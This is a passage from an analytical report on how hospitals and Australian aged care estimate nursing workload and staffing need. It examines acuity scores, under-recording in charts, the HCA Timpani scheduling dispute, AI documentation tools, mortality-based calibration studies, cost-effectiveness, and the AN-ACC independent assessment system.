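The correlations are negative, which is the right direction, because nurses with higher scores were less likely to call their assignments appropriate. But they are weak. Even for the strongest correlation, the ranking of the scores accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking of the answers. On the adult acute and labour units, the data were also compatible with no relationship.

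Part of the explanation is that nurses rarely complained. Three-quarters of the answers were "strongly agree", which left little variation for any score to predict. Womack and colleagues note that nurses take pride in coping with their patients and may not have wanted to tell a colleague that they were struggling. Conditions could also have changed during the four hours. The researchers suggest that delayed charting may have contributed too, by making the score artificially low. Nurses can also differ greatly in what they find heavy, as the Swiss workload ratings showed.

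This result is compatible with the 88% agreement at UCLA because the two tests measured different things. A nurse and the score may both correctly identify which of her four patients needs the most care, but neither her ranking nor the score shows whether four such patients are too many. UCLA had also had several years to adjust its tool, while Oregon tested Epic's rules before making any local changes. Womack and colleagues conclude that the score can add to a charge nurse's judgement but that she still needs to interpret it.

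### Changing the chart to improve the score

When a score misses some of nurses' work, a hospital can change either the scoring rules or the chart. In *Enhancing Documentation in the EHR to Reflect Nursing Workload*, Reinhartdt (2023) tried to prepare a change to the chart at the University of Utah Hospital. The hospital used Kronos OptiLink, a separate application that calculates workload from acuity and from admissions, discharges and transfers. Many nurses thought its results were inaccurate and had little confidence in it.

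In a master's project, Reinhartdt focused on lines, drains and airways, such as intravenous catheters and chest drains, which require regular checks and dressing changes. She audited charts on two acute care units, surveyed nurses and held a focus group. She found that nurses recorded much of the information about these devices as free text. A system that reads only set fields would miss that work even though nurses had recorded it. Reinhartdt proposed changes to the charting and a workload score for each task. Only four nurses answered the survey, and the project ended with proposals, so it doesn't show whether better charting would make the estimates more accurate.

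Adding new fields to the record would raise recorded need without any change in patients. If nurses are charting real work, the higher scores aren't inflated, but they are hard to compare with the old ones. If a ward's average rises from 300 to 330 points after the hospital adds fields, a manager should not assume that its patients have become 10% sicker. The manager also shouldn't lower the points per task to bring the average back to 300 before checking whether 300 was too low.

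Sentara has tried to avoid adding to nurses' paperwork, and Jones says the project helped remove duplicate entries. A more complete score is of little use to patients if the extra record-keeping leaves nurses less time with them.

### Legal duties to review the scores

California sets a minimum number of nurses, and Title 22 of its Code of Regulations also requires a committee to review each hospital's patient classification system at least once a year and determine whether it measures patients' care needs accurately. At least half of the committee's members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the committee finds that the system needs adjusting, the hospital has 30 days to make the changes. The hospital must also have a process for other staff to comment.

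These rules give bedside nurses real influence, and a yearly comparison like UCLA's is an obvious way to carry out the review. But the rules don't specify what the committee should compare the scores with. A committee could approve a tool because it ranks patients well, even if it scores all of them too low. Its members may also share the ward's idea of normal staffing, which is the main weakness of using nurses' judgement as a standard.

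In Illinois, a committee with a majority of direct-care nurses recommends the acuity tool that a hospital adopts. Womack and colleagues write that many states require staffing plans, minimum ratios or public reporting. A hospital can meet a requirement to publish its staffing plan without checking the estimate the plan is based on.

### What nurses and unions report

Nurses object to the scores partly because they can be hard to use in an argument about staffing. In *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, by Kennedy and Cockerell, an intensive care nurse describes a patient score that ran "on a scale of one to infinity". The nurse says that colleagues could no longer point to a number to show that a patient was too sick to share a nurse, because the score did not classify a patient's needs as low, medium or high. The same complaint would apply to Epic's score, which has no unit or maximum. At Sentara,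 however, a unit used its scores to argue for more staff. One difference may be that Sentara's charge nurses can open a report showing which tasks contribute most to a score.

Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, reports that 65% of hospital nursing professionals in one survey described behavioural tracking. This is relevant to workload scores because people who believe that software evaluates them from their entries may start to tailor their charting to it, though the figure is not direct evidence of whether the scores are accurate.

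National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, published a survey in 2024 and claimed in its headline that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". A survey of opinions can show that nurses fear harm or believe they have seen it, but data on patients would be needed to establish that patients were harmed. The union also campaigns against many of these systems, so its surveys are better evidence of what worries nurses than of how often the tools fail.

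*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, gives more detail on individual nurses' experiences. It lists the AI tools nurses encounter in a typical day and examines three: a scheduling system, a patient monitor and an AI charting tool from Epic. The list leaves out tools that assign points by fixed criteria, such as the Braden scale for pressure ulcers. By that test, Epic's standard workload score and Sentara's tool would not count as AI either, although they can affect a nurse's day just as much.

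The evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all from National Nurses United, according to a Chinese news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or how they differ between types of hospital. Small groups are still useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. They also argue that hospitals are short of staff because they cut costs, not because there are too few nurses. In that case, better estimates of need would help only if hospitals were willing to pay for the staff.

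### The dispute over Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed the scheduling system Timpani with the software company Palantir and has introduced it at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a *Wired* investigation in which nurses said that Timpani routinely schedules too few staff or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays, and often ignores their requests for shifts and days off. Some alleged that it had potentially harmed patients.

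Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, said that all four of her colleagues on recent shifts were junior and that she had delayed care for the sickest patients to guide these colleagues. Nurses in the AI Now focus groups said Timpani had scheduled people for six shifts in a row and had once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) also reports the six shifts in a row.

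HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions and that calling Timpani a tool for reducing staff at patients' expense misrepresents it. In reply to the AI Now report, HCA said that the views of 16 union members could not measure how well the software works. HCA is right about the sample, but its own evidence does not answer the complaint about staffing either. In a July 2026 paper, HCA executive Michael Schlosser wrote that Timpani had greatly reduced the time managers spend on schedules, reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention. He added that over 98% of schedules included a mix of skill and experience. A schedule could include that mix and still have too few nurses.

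HCA's figure for refused days off and one nurse's account of them could both be true. HCA says that nurses have to work on an average of 1% of the days they ask to have off. Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri, says that within a year of Timpani's arrival nearly every nurse there had worked at least one such day. If a nurse requests 52 days off a year and each request has a 1% chance of refusal, she has about a 41% chance of at least one refusal. For nearly every nurse to have had one, the refusal rate at that hospital would probably have to be several times the average, and a company-wide average of 1% could easily include such a hospital.

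#### What data Timpani uses

HCA has described Timpani's data only in general terms. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* lists staff preferences, "clinician talent profiles" and predicted patient volumes among the inputs to a "rules-based logic algorithm". Another article in that series says that machine learning predicts staffing needs and that the schedule accounts for expected demand on the unit and nurses' proficiency and preferences. The two descriptions are compatible if a learned model forecasts demand and fixed rules build the schedule. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, an HCA executive also mentions "system information", a term too vague to show which data it covers.

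None of these descriptions lists nurses' charting or an acuity score among Timpani's inputs, so the complaints are not evidence that under-recording has lowered its estimates. A forecast based on patient numbers would largely avoid that problem, because a hospital knows how many patients it has even when nurses are too busy to chart.

The descriptions also do not explain how Timpani calculates the number of nurses needed from the number of patients. If it correctly forecasts 30 patients on a ward, they require 165 hours of nursing a day at 5.5 registered-nurse hours per patient day, but 135 at 4.5. The difference is two and a half 12-hour shifts, and a better forecast would not show which rate is right. If HCA based the rate on past schedules or budgets, the software could perpetuate an old shortage even if it used no patient charts.

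Local managers could correct a bad estimate if they were free to change the schedule. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* reports that a manager reviews each schedule, and that preparing it takes an hour a month instead of 10 to 20. Nurses told *Wired* that some managers could edit schedules at first, but now have to send problems to a central team in Nashville. HCA states that nursing leaders decide, without specifying which leaders or how much they know about the ward.

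Outsiders currently have little chance of resolving the dispute. According to Bot Mutiny, National Nurses United represents about a tenth of HCA's 100,000 nurses and says that HCA has turned down its requests for information about the tool. The union also opposes Palantir, and hundreds of nurses protested against that company in August, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'* (2026). In July, Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued HCA, alleging that it had fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She says HCA routinely deleted the data Timpani uses to build schedules, making it impossible to audit how well the tool worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when *Wired* published its report, and the allegation remains unproven. An audit would need at least the forecast, the number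 of nurses Timpani recommended, the number who worked and the number of patients who came.

### When AI drafts the record

Every method that reads nurses' entries will have to account for software writing some of them. Hughes (2026), in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*, reports that since September nurses in the United States have been able to use an AI agent from Oracle, a supplier of electronic records. The agent lets them search charts by voice and generates nursing summaries. Other systems use ambient listening, in which a microphone picks up speech in the room and software drafts the documentation.

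Ambient listening could reduce under-recording. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise says it captures care that previously went unrecorded. But nurses have to say aloud what they are doing, and Goettl thinks schools will need to teach this. If a nurse silently checks a drain while talking about the patient's family, the software can't record the check. In children's wards, the software also has to distinguish the patient from relatives.

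A microphone that stays in the room could pick up some unmet needs. If a patient asks for help to the toilet and nobody comes for half an hour, the request might enter the record even though no nurse had time to chart it. Developers would have to design for this, since a tool that drafts notes only on the care nurses provide would leave the request out. Continuous recording would also raise serious privacy concerns, and Goettl already asks where these conversations will be stored.

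Summaries of existing entries are less promising as a source of new information. HCA has piloted a tool called Nurse Handoff in five hospitals. According to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*, it prepares reports for the next shift from notes, orders and tests. If nobody charted that a patient missed two meals, the report cannot include it. The report may still look complete, and a nurse starting a busy shift might not think to ask about meals.

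Drafts can also record care that never took place. In the AI Now report, a fictional nurse who represents the experiences of several real nurses spends part of her shift looking for errors in AI-generated charting. Hurried nurses have less time for such checks. If a nurse approved a draft saying that a patient had been turned when nobody had done so, the record would hide missed care, as the false entries described by nurses in Zhejiang did.

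The effect on a rule-based score depends on where the software puts its text. If the rules read only set fields, a free-text note adds no points, which was the problem at Utah. If the software fills in those fields, scores could rise sharply. In the Italian study of surgical patients, observers found that the records included 40% of nurses' activities. If a microphone raised that share to 80% on a ward with the same recording habits, the number of entries would double for the same work.

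A hospital could allow for that by halving the points, but only once every ward had the new system. During the rollout, a ward with microphones would appear to need about twice as much nursing as an identical ward without them. If the hospital sent nurses where the scores were highest, the ward still charting by hand would lose staff and have even less time to chart.

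## Studies linking estimated shortfalls to patient outcomes

Researchers can check a staffing estimate against patient deaths, because hospitals record deaths regardless of what nurses had time to chart or how heavy they found the shift. If the estimate is right, more patients should come to harm when staffing falls below it, and adding staff beyond it should make little difference.

Suppose a ward needs 100 units of nursing time. Of every 1,000 patients, 48 die when the ward has 80 units, 44 when it has 90, and 40 when it has 100 or 110. If the ward's tool estimated the need at 83 units, deaths would keep falling past that level until staffing reached 100, which would show that the estimate was too low.

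The levelling off is the important part of this test. On the same ward, deaths are higher when staffing is below 85 than above it, and the same is true of 95. A tool that recommended either figure would pass if researchers only compared days below the recommendation with days above it.

### How confounding can distort the test

Wards with sicker patients usually have more nurses and more deaths, so comparing wards could make higher staffing appear to increase deaths. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) studied one English hospital where registered-nurse hours per patient day ranged from 2.9 on a respiratory ward to 9.6 on a high-care kidney ward. It therefore compared each day's staffing with the same ward's average. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues,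 2022) also adjusted for lasting differences between wards.

Day-to-day changes can still mislead. Suppose a manager raises staffing from 100 to 110 whenever a ward has unusually sick patients. Deaths might then be as high at 110 as at 100, even though the extra nurses saved lives. The benefit of staffing would appear to level off at 100, so a threshold in the data doesn't prove that staffing was sufficient. Short staffing can also look more harmful than it is. An outbreak of infection can fill a ward with very sick patients, which leaves fewer nursing hours for each of them and also causes more deaths.

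Adjusting for illness helps if the measure of illness doesn't depend on staffing. Griffiths and colleagues used each patient's first early warning score because later scores might reflect the care the patient had received.

Under-recording can also make the shortfall look smaller than it is. In the feedback-loop model, a ward with a need of 100, staffing of 80 and k = 0.8 has a recorded need of 84. A true shortfall of 20 units then appears as four, and a study using that day's scores would exaggerate the harm from each missing unit. Measuring staffing against a fixed plan avoids this error, but then a day with unusually sick patients counts as fully staffed if the planned number of nurses came to work.

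### The American, English and Finnish cohorts

Needleman and colleagues followed patients in one American hospital and compared each shift's staffing with a target from a commercial classification system. According to Griffiths and colleagues' review, the hazard of death (the rate at which patients die at a given point in their stay) rose by 2% for every shift a patient spent on a ward eight or more nursing hours below target. The hazard also rose when patients spent shifts on wards with unusually high patient turnover, which suggests that admissions and discharges created work the system didn't count.

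The English cohort covered 138,133 admissions to the same 32 wards as the study of missed vital signs. The hospital had used the Safer Nursing Care Tool to set its planned staffing. In *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2018) tried three definitions of low staffing and counted how many of a patient's first five days met each definition.

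| Registered-nurse staffing | Share of all ward days | Change in hazard of death per day (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the planned level | 67% | 9% higher (6% to 11% higher) |
| Below the ward's own average | 54% | 3% higher (1% to 6% higher) |
| Below 80% of the ward's average | 10% | 2% lower (6% lower to 2% higher) |

The 9% figure may not be good evidence for the tool, even though days below its recommended level were more dangerous than days below the average. The two levels are close together, because wards had 95% of their planned registered-nurse hours on average, and it seems unlikely that such a small change in the cut-off would triple the effect of a missing nurse. Wards presumably differed in how often they fell below plan, so some of the 9% could come from other differences between wards that the analysis did not fully remove.

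Griffiths and colleagues doubt the staffing data behind the last row, which appears to show that severe shortages are harmless. The roster did not record nurses who moved from other wards to fill large gaps, so the worst days in the data were probably better staffed than they looked.

To look for a threshold, the researchers also treated staffing as a continuous quantity. Each additional registered-nurse hour available to a patient over the first five days, relative to the ward's average, was associated with a 3% lower hazard of death. When they allowed this relationship to be nonlinear, they found no significant change in slope at the planned staffing level or anywhere else. This is weak evidence against a threshold because the confidence interval for the 3% reduction ran from 6% to zero. Data that can barely distinguish the effect from zero are unlikely to show whether it shrinks when staffing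 exceeds the plan.

The pattern was different for nursing assistants. Deaths rose when wards had either fewer or more assistants than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that there may be an optimal number of assistants, near the planned level, but a curved model did not fit the data better than a straight line. Managers might also have sent extra assistants to wards whose patients needed more help. The researchers consider this unlikely because assistant staffing was unrelated to patients' risk of death, but that risk is a poor measure of how much help a patient needs with washing or eating.

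The Finnish studies of RAFAELA tested a recommended level most directly. Deaths were more common when the workload exceeded the "optimal" level, but they kept falling when staffing was more generous than that level required. Griffiths and colleagues report that the Finnish patient scores were not clearly better than a simple count of patients per nurse when researchers compared their usefulness for decisions.

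### Larger and newer studies

The largest of the English studies, *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025), covers 626,313 patients on 185 units in four hospital trusts between 2015 and 2020. The researchers had no consistent record of planned staffing, so they counted a day as understaffed if staffing was below the ward's average. Each day short of registered nurses among a patient's first five raised the patient's hazard of death by 8%, and each day short of support staff raised it by 7%. If the daily effects multiply, five days short of registered nurses would raise the hazard by 46%.

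The effect grew when Saville and colleagues set the cut-off for registered nurses above the average. That would be expected if many days at or slightly above the average were also short of nurses, but surprising if average staffing were enough.

Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. They counted patients as understaffed if the nursing hours during their stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. After adjustment, these patients had 22% higher odds of dying in hospital. They were also somewhat sicker on the unadjusted figures, with 20% arriving by ambulance compared with 16% of the others.

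The researchers also paired each understaffed patient with a similar patient who had more nursing. Among 28,846 pairs, 905 understaffed patients died, compared with 807 of the others. That is about 12% more deaths, roughly half the effect in the main regression. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how researchers adjust for illness.

Morioka and colleagues then moved the cut-off in steps from 15% below the median to 15% above it. Patients below the cut-off died more often at every step. The researchers present the median as a practical benchmark for managers, but these results give no reason to prefer it to the other cut-offs. They acknowledge that using the median may make chronically low staffing seem normal.

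Griffiths and Saville co-authored both the English and Japanese studies, so the two are not fully independent, even though they come from different countries. Like the Swiss workload study, both compare each ward's staffing with its own usual level, so neither directly tests a tool's estimate of need.

#### A study that found a threshold

Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* by calculating the requirement from nurses' care plans. They used records of 183,085 patients from eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017. Their classification system converted the main problem in a patient's first care plan into the registered-nurse hours required per day. The patient's "coverage" was the hours available on the unit divided by the hours required. Patients required 4.5 hours on average and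 had 2.6 available.

Patients with more than 90% coverage had a 59% lower risk of death than the others. Deaths were least common when coverage was between about 75% and 125%, and became more common again above that range. This looks like the threshold the other studies did not find.

A closer look at the groups suggests that much of the effect comes from how ill the patients were:

| Patient group | Hours required | Hours available | Average coverage | Died in hospital |
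|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acute" (lowest requirement) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| "Preintensive" | 7.9 | 2.4 | 30.3% | 5.5% |

Both groups had nearly the same amount of nursing available. The second group's coverage was a third of the first's because its patients needed more care, and such patients are more likely to die whatever the staffing. The researchers adjusted for age, reason for admission and several other factors, but not for patients' other illnesses. They also chose the 90% cut-off based on where harm was lowest in the same data, so the analysis doesn't test that figure independently. The rise in deaths at very high coverage could mean that some well-staffed units took very sick patients.

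Juvé-Udina and colleagues make a good argument, however, against comparing a ward's staffing with its own average. Where hospitals have been short of nurses for years, they say, a ward's usual staffing is a poor guide to how many nurses it needs. Their coverage measure at least allows for the possibility that every ward is understaffed, which the comparison with an average rules out.

#### Nurses' ratings and deaths

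*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, an American study from September 2026, connects deaths with nurses' own judgement of staffing. It covers 941 hospitals and more than 1.17 million Medicare admissions. Among medical patients, 30-day mortality was 1.13 percentage points higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, and the researchers attribute 40% of the difference to staffing. Among surgical patients, the difference was 0.48 points, and they attribute 45% of it to staffing.

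Unlike the quality ratings in the Dutch survey by van der Mark and colleagues, the death data in the American study came from insurance claims, so a nurse's mood could not have affected both measures. This makes it more credible that nurses' ratings reflect real danger to patients. But the study compared hospitals at one point in time, and nurses in a badly run hospital might call their workload unsafe partly because of the hospital's other problems. The study also does not show how high the ratings would have to be before better staffing stopped saving lives.

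### Why deaths may keep falling above the recommended level

The American, English and Finnish results suggest that staffing tools track workload, since patients fared worse when staffing fell below the level the tools recommended. But the English and Finnish studies found no sign that this level was enough, which matches reports from nurses on wards using the Safer Nursing Care Tool. The standard may be too low, as it would be if short staffing had influenced the timings, nurses' judgement or records used to set it.

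The same result would appear if the benefit of extra nurses never stopped. On the invented ward, deaths fell from 48 to 44 to 40 and then stayed at 40. Suppose that on a second ward they kept falling, to 37 with 110 units of staffing and 35 with 120. If neither ward ever had more than 95 units, their data would look identical. On both wards, deaths would keep falling as staffing rose above the tool's estimate of 83, and nobody could tell whether the benefit ended at 100.

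Griffiths and colleagues think English hospitals may have too few registered nurses to reach the point where each additional nurse helps less. They cite an analysis of North American studies in which additional nurses did make less difference at higher staffing levels. That fits a curve that flattens gradually, with no sharp bend to mark the correct level.

The systematic review *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* reports that seven of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to significantly lower mortality. Most of the analyses assumed that each additional nurse had the same effect, so they could not have detected whether the effect changes with the level of staffing.

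Variation in need can also hide a threshold. If a ward needs 80 units on half of all days and 120 on the other half, a plan of 100 matches the average, but raising staffing to 110 would still help patients on the busy days. A study that compared staffing with the plan would find that deaths kept falling as staffing rose above it, even though the tool had estimated average need correctly. Finding no threshold is therefore a reason to doubt that the recommended staffing is enough for every day, but it doesn't measure how far the estimate is from average need.

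### Cost and acceptable risk

If harm falls steadily as staffing rises, a hospital cannot decide from outcomes alone when to stop adding staff. It also has to decide how much it will pay to reduce the risk further.

Suppose an extra nursing hour per patient day costs £30 and patients stay for seven days. The extra care then costs £210 per patient. If it lowers the risk of death from 4.0% to 3.7%, the hospital spends £70,000 for each death it prevents, or £7,000 per year of life if each patient saved lives another ten years. A second extra hour that prevents half as many deaths would cost £14,000 per year of life. A hospital willing to pay £10,000 per year of life would stop after the first hour, while one willing to pay £20,000 would also fund the second, even if their patients were identical and both hospitals had read the evidence correctly.

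Need therefore has no single value until somebody states the standard of care, including the risk the hospital will accept. A tool that gives one figure has such a standard built in, usually an unstated one.

Estimates suggest that extra nurses can be good value. Three Australian hospitals adopted minimum nursing hours per patient day for six types of ward. Staffing rose and several outcomes improved, including mortality. Griffiths and colleagues report a cost of AUD 8,907 per year of life gained. Other changes in the hospitals at the same time may have contributed to the improvement. The figure is also an average for the whole increase in staffing, so adding another nurse could cost considerably more per year of life gained.

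Saville and colleagues estimate that bringing all understaffed days in the English trusts they studied up to the ward average would cost £2,778 per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by the patient's health. They compare this with a threshold of £10,000. Using agency nurses would be worse value, because agency staff prevented 62% fewer deaths than permanent staff in the researchers' earlier analysis. But raising staffing on every day below the ward average would also raise the average, and some days would then count as understaffed against the new one.

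Including the value of shorter stays turns the £2,778 cost into a saving of £4,728. This part of the result is less convincing because it relies on stays being 69% longer for patients who were short of registered nurses on all of their first five days. In Japan, patients who experienced understaffing stayed 1.2 days longer, or about 9%. The studies measured understaffing differently, but such a large gap suggests that the English figure partly reflects how ill patients were or how busy the wards were.

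### Deaths and recorded harm as a reference standard

A single ward has too few deaths to calibrate its staffing against them. In the English cohort, the average ward had about 1,400 admissions and 59 deaths a year. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that an additional registered-nurse hour per patient day would lower the hazard of death by 8% for a patient with a typical length of stay. That would prevent about five deaths a year on the average ward, but annual deaths vary by about eight by chance. The ward would need roughly 20 years of records before the change and another 20 after it to be reasonably sure of the effect.

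Harm can also appear long after the shift that caused it. A patient who wasn't helped out of bed on Monday may develop pneumonia on Thursday, on another ward, and die at home the following week. Researchers can account for some of this delay by adding up each patient's exposure to low staffing and counting deaths after discharge, as Saville and colleagues did, but those results come too late for a manager deciding where to send a nurse this afternoon.

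Mortality also doesn't reflect much of what nurses do. Setting the Safer Nursing Care Tool's weights to minimise deaths would probably shift nurses from stable but dependent patients to unstable ones. The dependent patients might survive just as often but wait longer for help with eating, washing and using the toilet.

Outcomes such as pressure ulcers and falls cover more of this work, but records of them can also be incomplete. In Catalonia, the high-tech hospitals had better staffing coverage than the others (72% against 58%) and lower mortality, yet they reported more adverse events. Juvé-Udina and colleagues say these hospitals had more accurate data on such events, and that the rates across the study were probably too low.

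Recorded harm could also rise over time at a hospital that improved its staffing. Suppose ten patients on a short-staffed ward develop pressure ulcers in a year, and nurses find and chart six of them. With more staff, only seven patients develop ulcers, but the nurses have time to check everyone's skin and chart all seven. The recorded number rises from six to seven, although three fewer patients were harmed.

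## Ways to calibrate an estimate against independent evidence

To find out whether its estimate of need is too low, a hospital has to check it against a measure that doesn't fall when a ward is short of nurses. The table compares five candidates.

| Standard | Does staffing affect it? | Does the rater gain from the answer? | What it omits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered time | Yes, directly | Observers do not | Care that nobody gave | High with observers, low with charted activities |
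| Nurses' judgement | Yes, through what nurses are used to | Yes, a high rating may bring more staff | Need that staff no longer notice | Low |
| Independent assessment | Somewhat, because assessors use the ward's records and talk to its staff | Not if their pay is the same whatever they find | Changes after the visit | High per patient |
| Outcomes | Yes, and it also affects how much harm nurses record | Not for deaths | Comfort, dignity and much daily care | Low per record, but takes many wards and years |
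| Expert statement of required care | Only through the experts' own experience | Possibly, if they represent nurses or whoever pays them | Unusual patients and interruptions | Moderate, and recurs as practice changes |

Death rates can be used to test whether a staffing level is high enough, because they depend on staffing, but most outcome studies found no clear level at which extra nurses stopped helping. An independent assessor can establish that a patient needs a full wash and two people to turn him, and an expert statement gives the time this takes when nobody is hurrying. Neither answer depends on whether the ward provided this care.

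### Why Australia stopped using care homes' own scores

Australia has tried independent assessment nationally in residential aged care. Until 2022, homes rated their own residents with the Aged Care Funding Instrument (ACFI), and the ratings determined most of the government's subsidy. Staff rated need as nil, low, medium or high in three areas: daily activities, behaviour and complex health care. Under the rates in the Australian Government's *Residential aged care funding arrangements* (2021), rating a resident high rather than medium for daily activities raised the subsidy by A$32 a day, or about A$11,700 a year.

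Government reviewers checked 1,808 ratings between April and June 2019, lowering 39% and raising only seven. If they concentrated on suspicious claims, the share of inflated ratings among all residents would have been smaller. Reviewers looking for overpayment also had little reason to search for needs that a home had missed.

Spending provides further evidence that scores were inflated. The average subsidy per resident grew nearly three times as much as wage and price indices, and the government found no rise in frailty to match the surge in claims in the mid-2010s. But wages had also grown about twice as fast as the official annual increases in the rates, so the subsidies of a home that scored honestly would not have kept up with wages. This resembles the theoretical ward where inflated scores make up for an inadequate budget. The Australian Government conceded that it could not tell how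 much of the growth came from greater need and how much from the way homes claimed.

The old tool also distorted care by tying funding to particular treatments. Homes routinely gave 20-minute physiotherapy sessions for pain to residents who might have done better with light exercise, and a home could receive more money when a resident became less mobile. Homes spent roughly A$200 million a year on specialist staff and consultants for the ratings, and some consultants worked on a "no win no fee" basis.

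### What changed with outside assessors

Independent assessors took over resident assessments from care workers on 1 October 2022, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Residential aged care funding reform*. The assessors, who are nurses, physiotherapists and occupational therapists, place each permanent resident in one of 13 classes under the Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC). Class 1 is for people who enter a home for palliative care. For everyone else, the class depends first on mobility, then on factors such as cognition, physical function and the risk of pressure sores.

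The classes came from a University of Wollongong study of more than 3,000 residents. Westera, Snoek and colleagues, in *The Resource Utilisation and Classification Study*, report that an earlier review found the old payments reflected neither residents' needs nor the relative costs of care. The Department of Health's *Resource Utilisation and Classification Study* (2019) shows the mismatch. Residents in Class 2, who are independent, had a relative cost of 0.37 but a relative payment of 0.76. Those in Class 13, the most dependent, had a relative cost of 1.95 but a relative payment of 1.16.

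Some of that gap may come from how the costs are measured. About half of a home's care costs are shared among all residents, whatever their class. If the relative costs leave out this half, adding it back narrows their range to about 0.69–1.48. That is still wider than the range of payments, so the old scores did understate the differences between residents.

From April 2021, outside assessors rated aged care residents while the old ratings still determined funding. Taylor Fry's *Quality Assurance of the Australian National Aged Care Classification* (2022) analysed 195,370 of these "shadow" assessments. They placed a smaller share of residents in Classes 2 and 3, and a larger share in Classes 7 and 8, than an earlier trial in 122 homes had. The health department traced this to a change in training, in which assessors were taught not to rate people with dementia as independently mobile.

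Under the staffing rules in force since October 2025, a Class 2 resident counts for 128 minutes of care a day and a Class 8 resident for 232. A resident whom that instruction moved from Class 2 to Class 8 would therefore appear to need 81% more care without having changed. The new instruction may well be right, since someone who can walk but forgets where he is going needs supervision. But it shows that the level of the scores can depend on a convention even when the assessors have nothing to gain.

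Taylor Fry noticed the shift because it compared the distribution of classes with the trial's. It also looked for homes and individual assessors with unusual distributions, and for assessors who worked suspiciously fast. But once there were more than 50,000 shadow assessments, it used those as the baseline instead of the trial, so a drift common to all assessors would have become part of the baseline.

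Later reviews focused on whether assessors agreed with each other. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *AN-ACC Inter-rater Reliability Analysis* (2026), pairs of assessors rated the same resident on the same day in August and September 2025. They chose the same class in 87.5% of 1,693 cases, and most disagreements were small. According to the analysis, agreement cannot show that a class is correct. Both assessors read the same records and, where appropriate, talked to the same staff together. If the home had never recorded that a resident wandered at night, both could miss it. EY's *AN-ACC Inter-rater Reliability Analysis* (2024) found 86% agreement in the previous round, but both assessors in each pair came from a single assessment organisation, so differences in rating habits between organisations would not have shown up.

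Homes still influence which residents the assessors see again. By July 2026, assessors had completed 702,730 assessments, 56% of them reclassifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Residential Aged Care Funding Assessments Dashboard* (2026). A home has a good reason to request a reclassification when a resident gets worse, but not when one improves. The royal commission whose report shaped the reform recommended that homes not have to report improvements, so that they would not lose money by helping residents recover.

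Under such a rule, average recorded need can gradually rise. Suppose that in a home with 100 residents, ten come to need 50 minutes more a day and ten need 50 minutes less. If assessors see only those who got worse, recorded need rises by five minutes a day per resident, although average need hasn't changed. Mirus Australia, a company that sells services to care homes, says reassessments led to a significant rise in recorded needs over the first two years, after which claims stabilised.

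### How Australia turns a class into minutes of care

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Care minutes* (2026) sets a daily number of minutes for each class an assessor can assign to a resident, and a home's staffing target is the average over its residents. For example, a home with 30 residents in Class 5 (185 minutes), 40 in Class 7 (215) and 30 in Class 13 (268) has a target of about 222 minutes per resident per day.

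The national benchmark is 215 minutes, including 44 from a registered nurse. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) traces the policy to the royal commission, which recommended a minimum standard of staff time that varied with residents' needs. The minutes for each class match its funding, which follows the relative costs of care. Independent assessment therefore determines which homes need more staff than others, while the overall level is a policy decision.

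The relative costs can carry a past shortage of care into the new weights. If homes gave residents with dementia too little supervision, those residents would look cheap to care for, and the next set of weights would allow them too little time. Ageing Australia's *Submission to IHACPA 2027 28 Consultation for Residential Aged Care Pricing* (2026) argues that the system favours physical dependency over cognitive impairment, difficult behaviour and supervision. Ageing Australia represents providers, who would gain from higher weights, but cost studies can miss supervision.

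The pricing authority, IHACPA, protects the overall price from the same problem. Its *Residential Aged Care Pricing Advice 2026–27* (2026) starts with what homes spent in 2023–24, then adjusts labour costs to cover the care minutes homes are supposed to deliver. If a home provided 200 minutes when its target was 215, the missing 15 minutes do not lower the next price. A hospital that calculates staffing weights from delivered care could make a similar correction if it had a separate statement of the care patients should have received.

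### What does not carry over to a hospital ward

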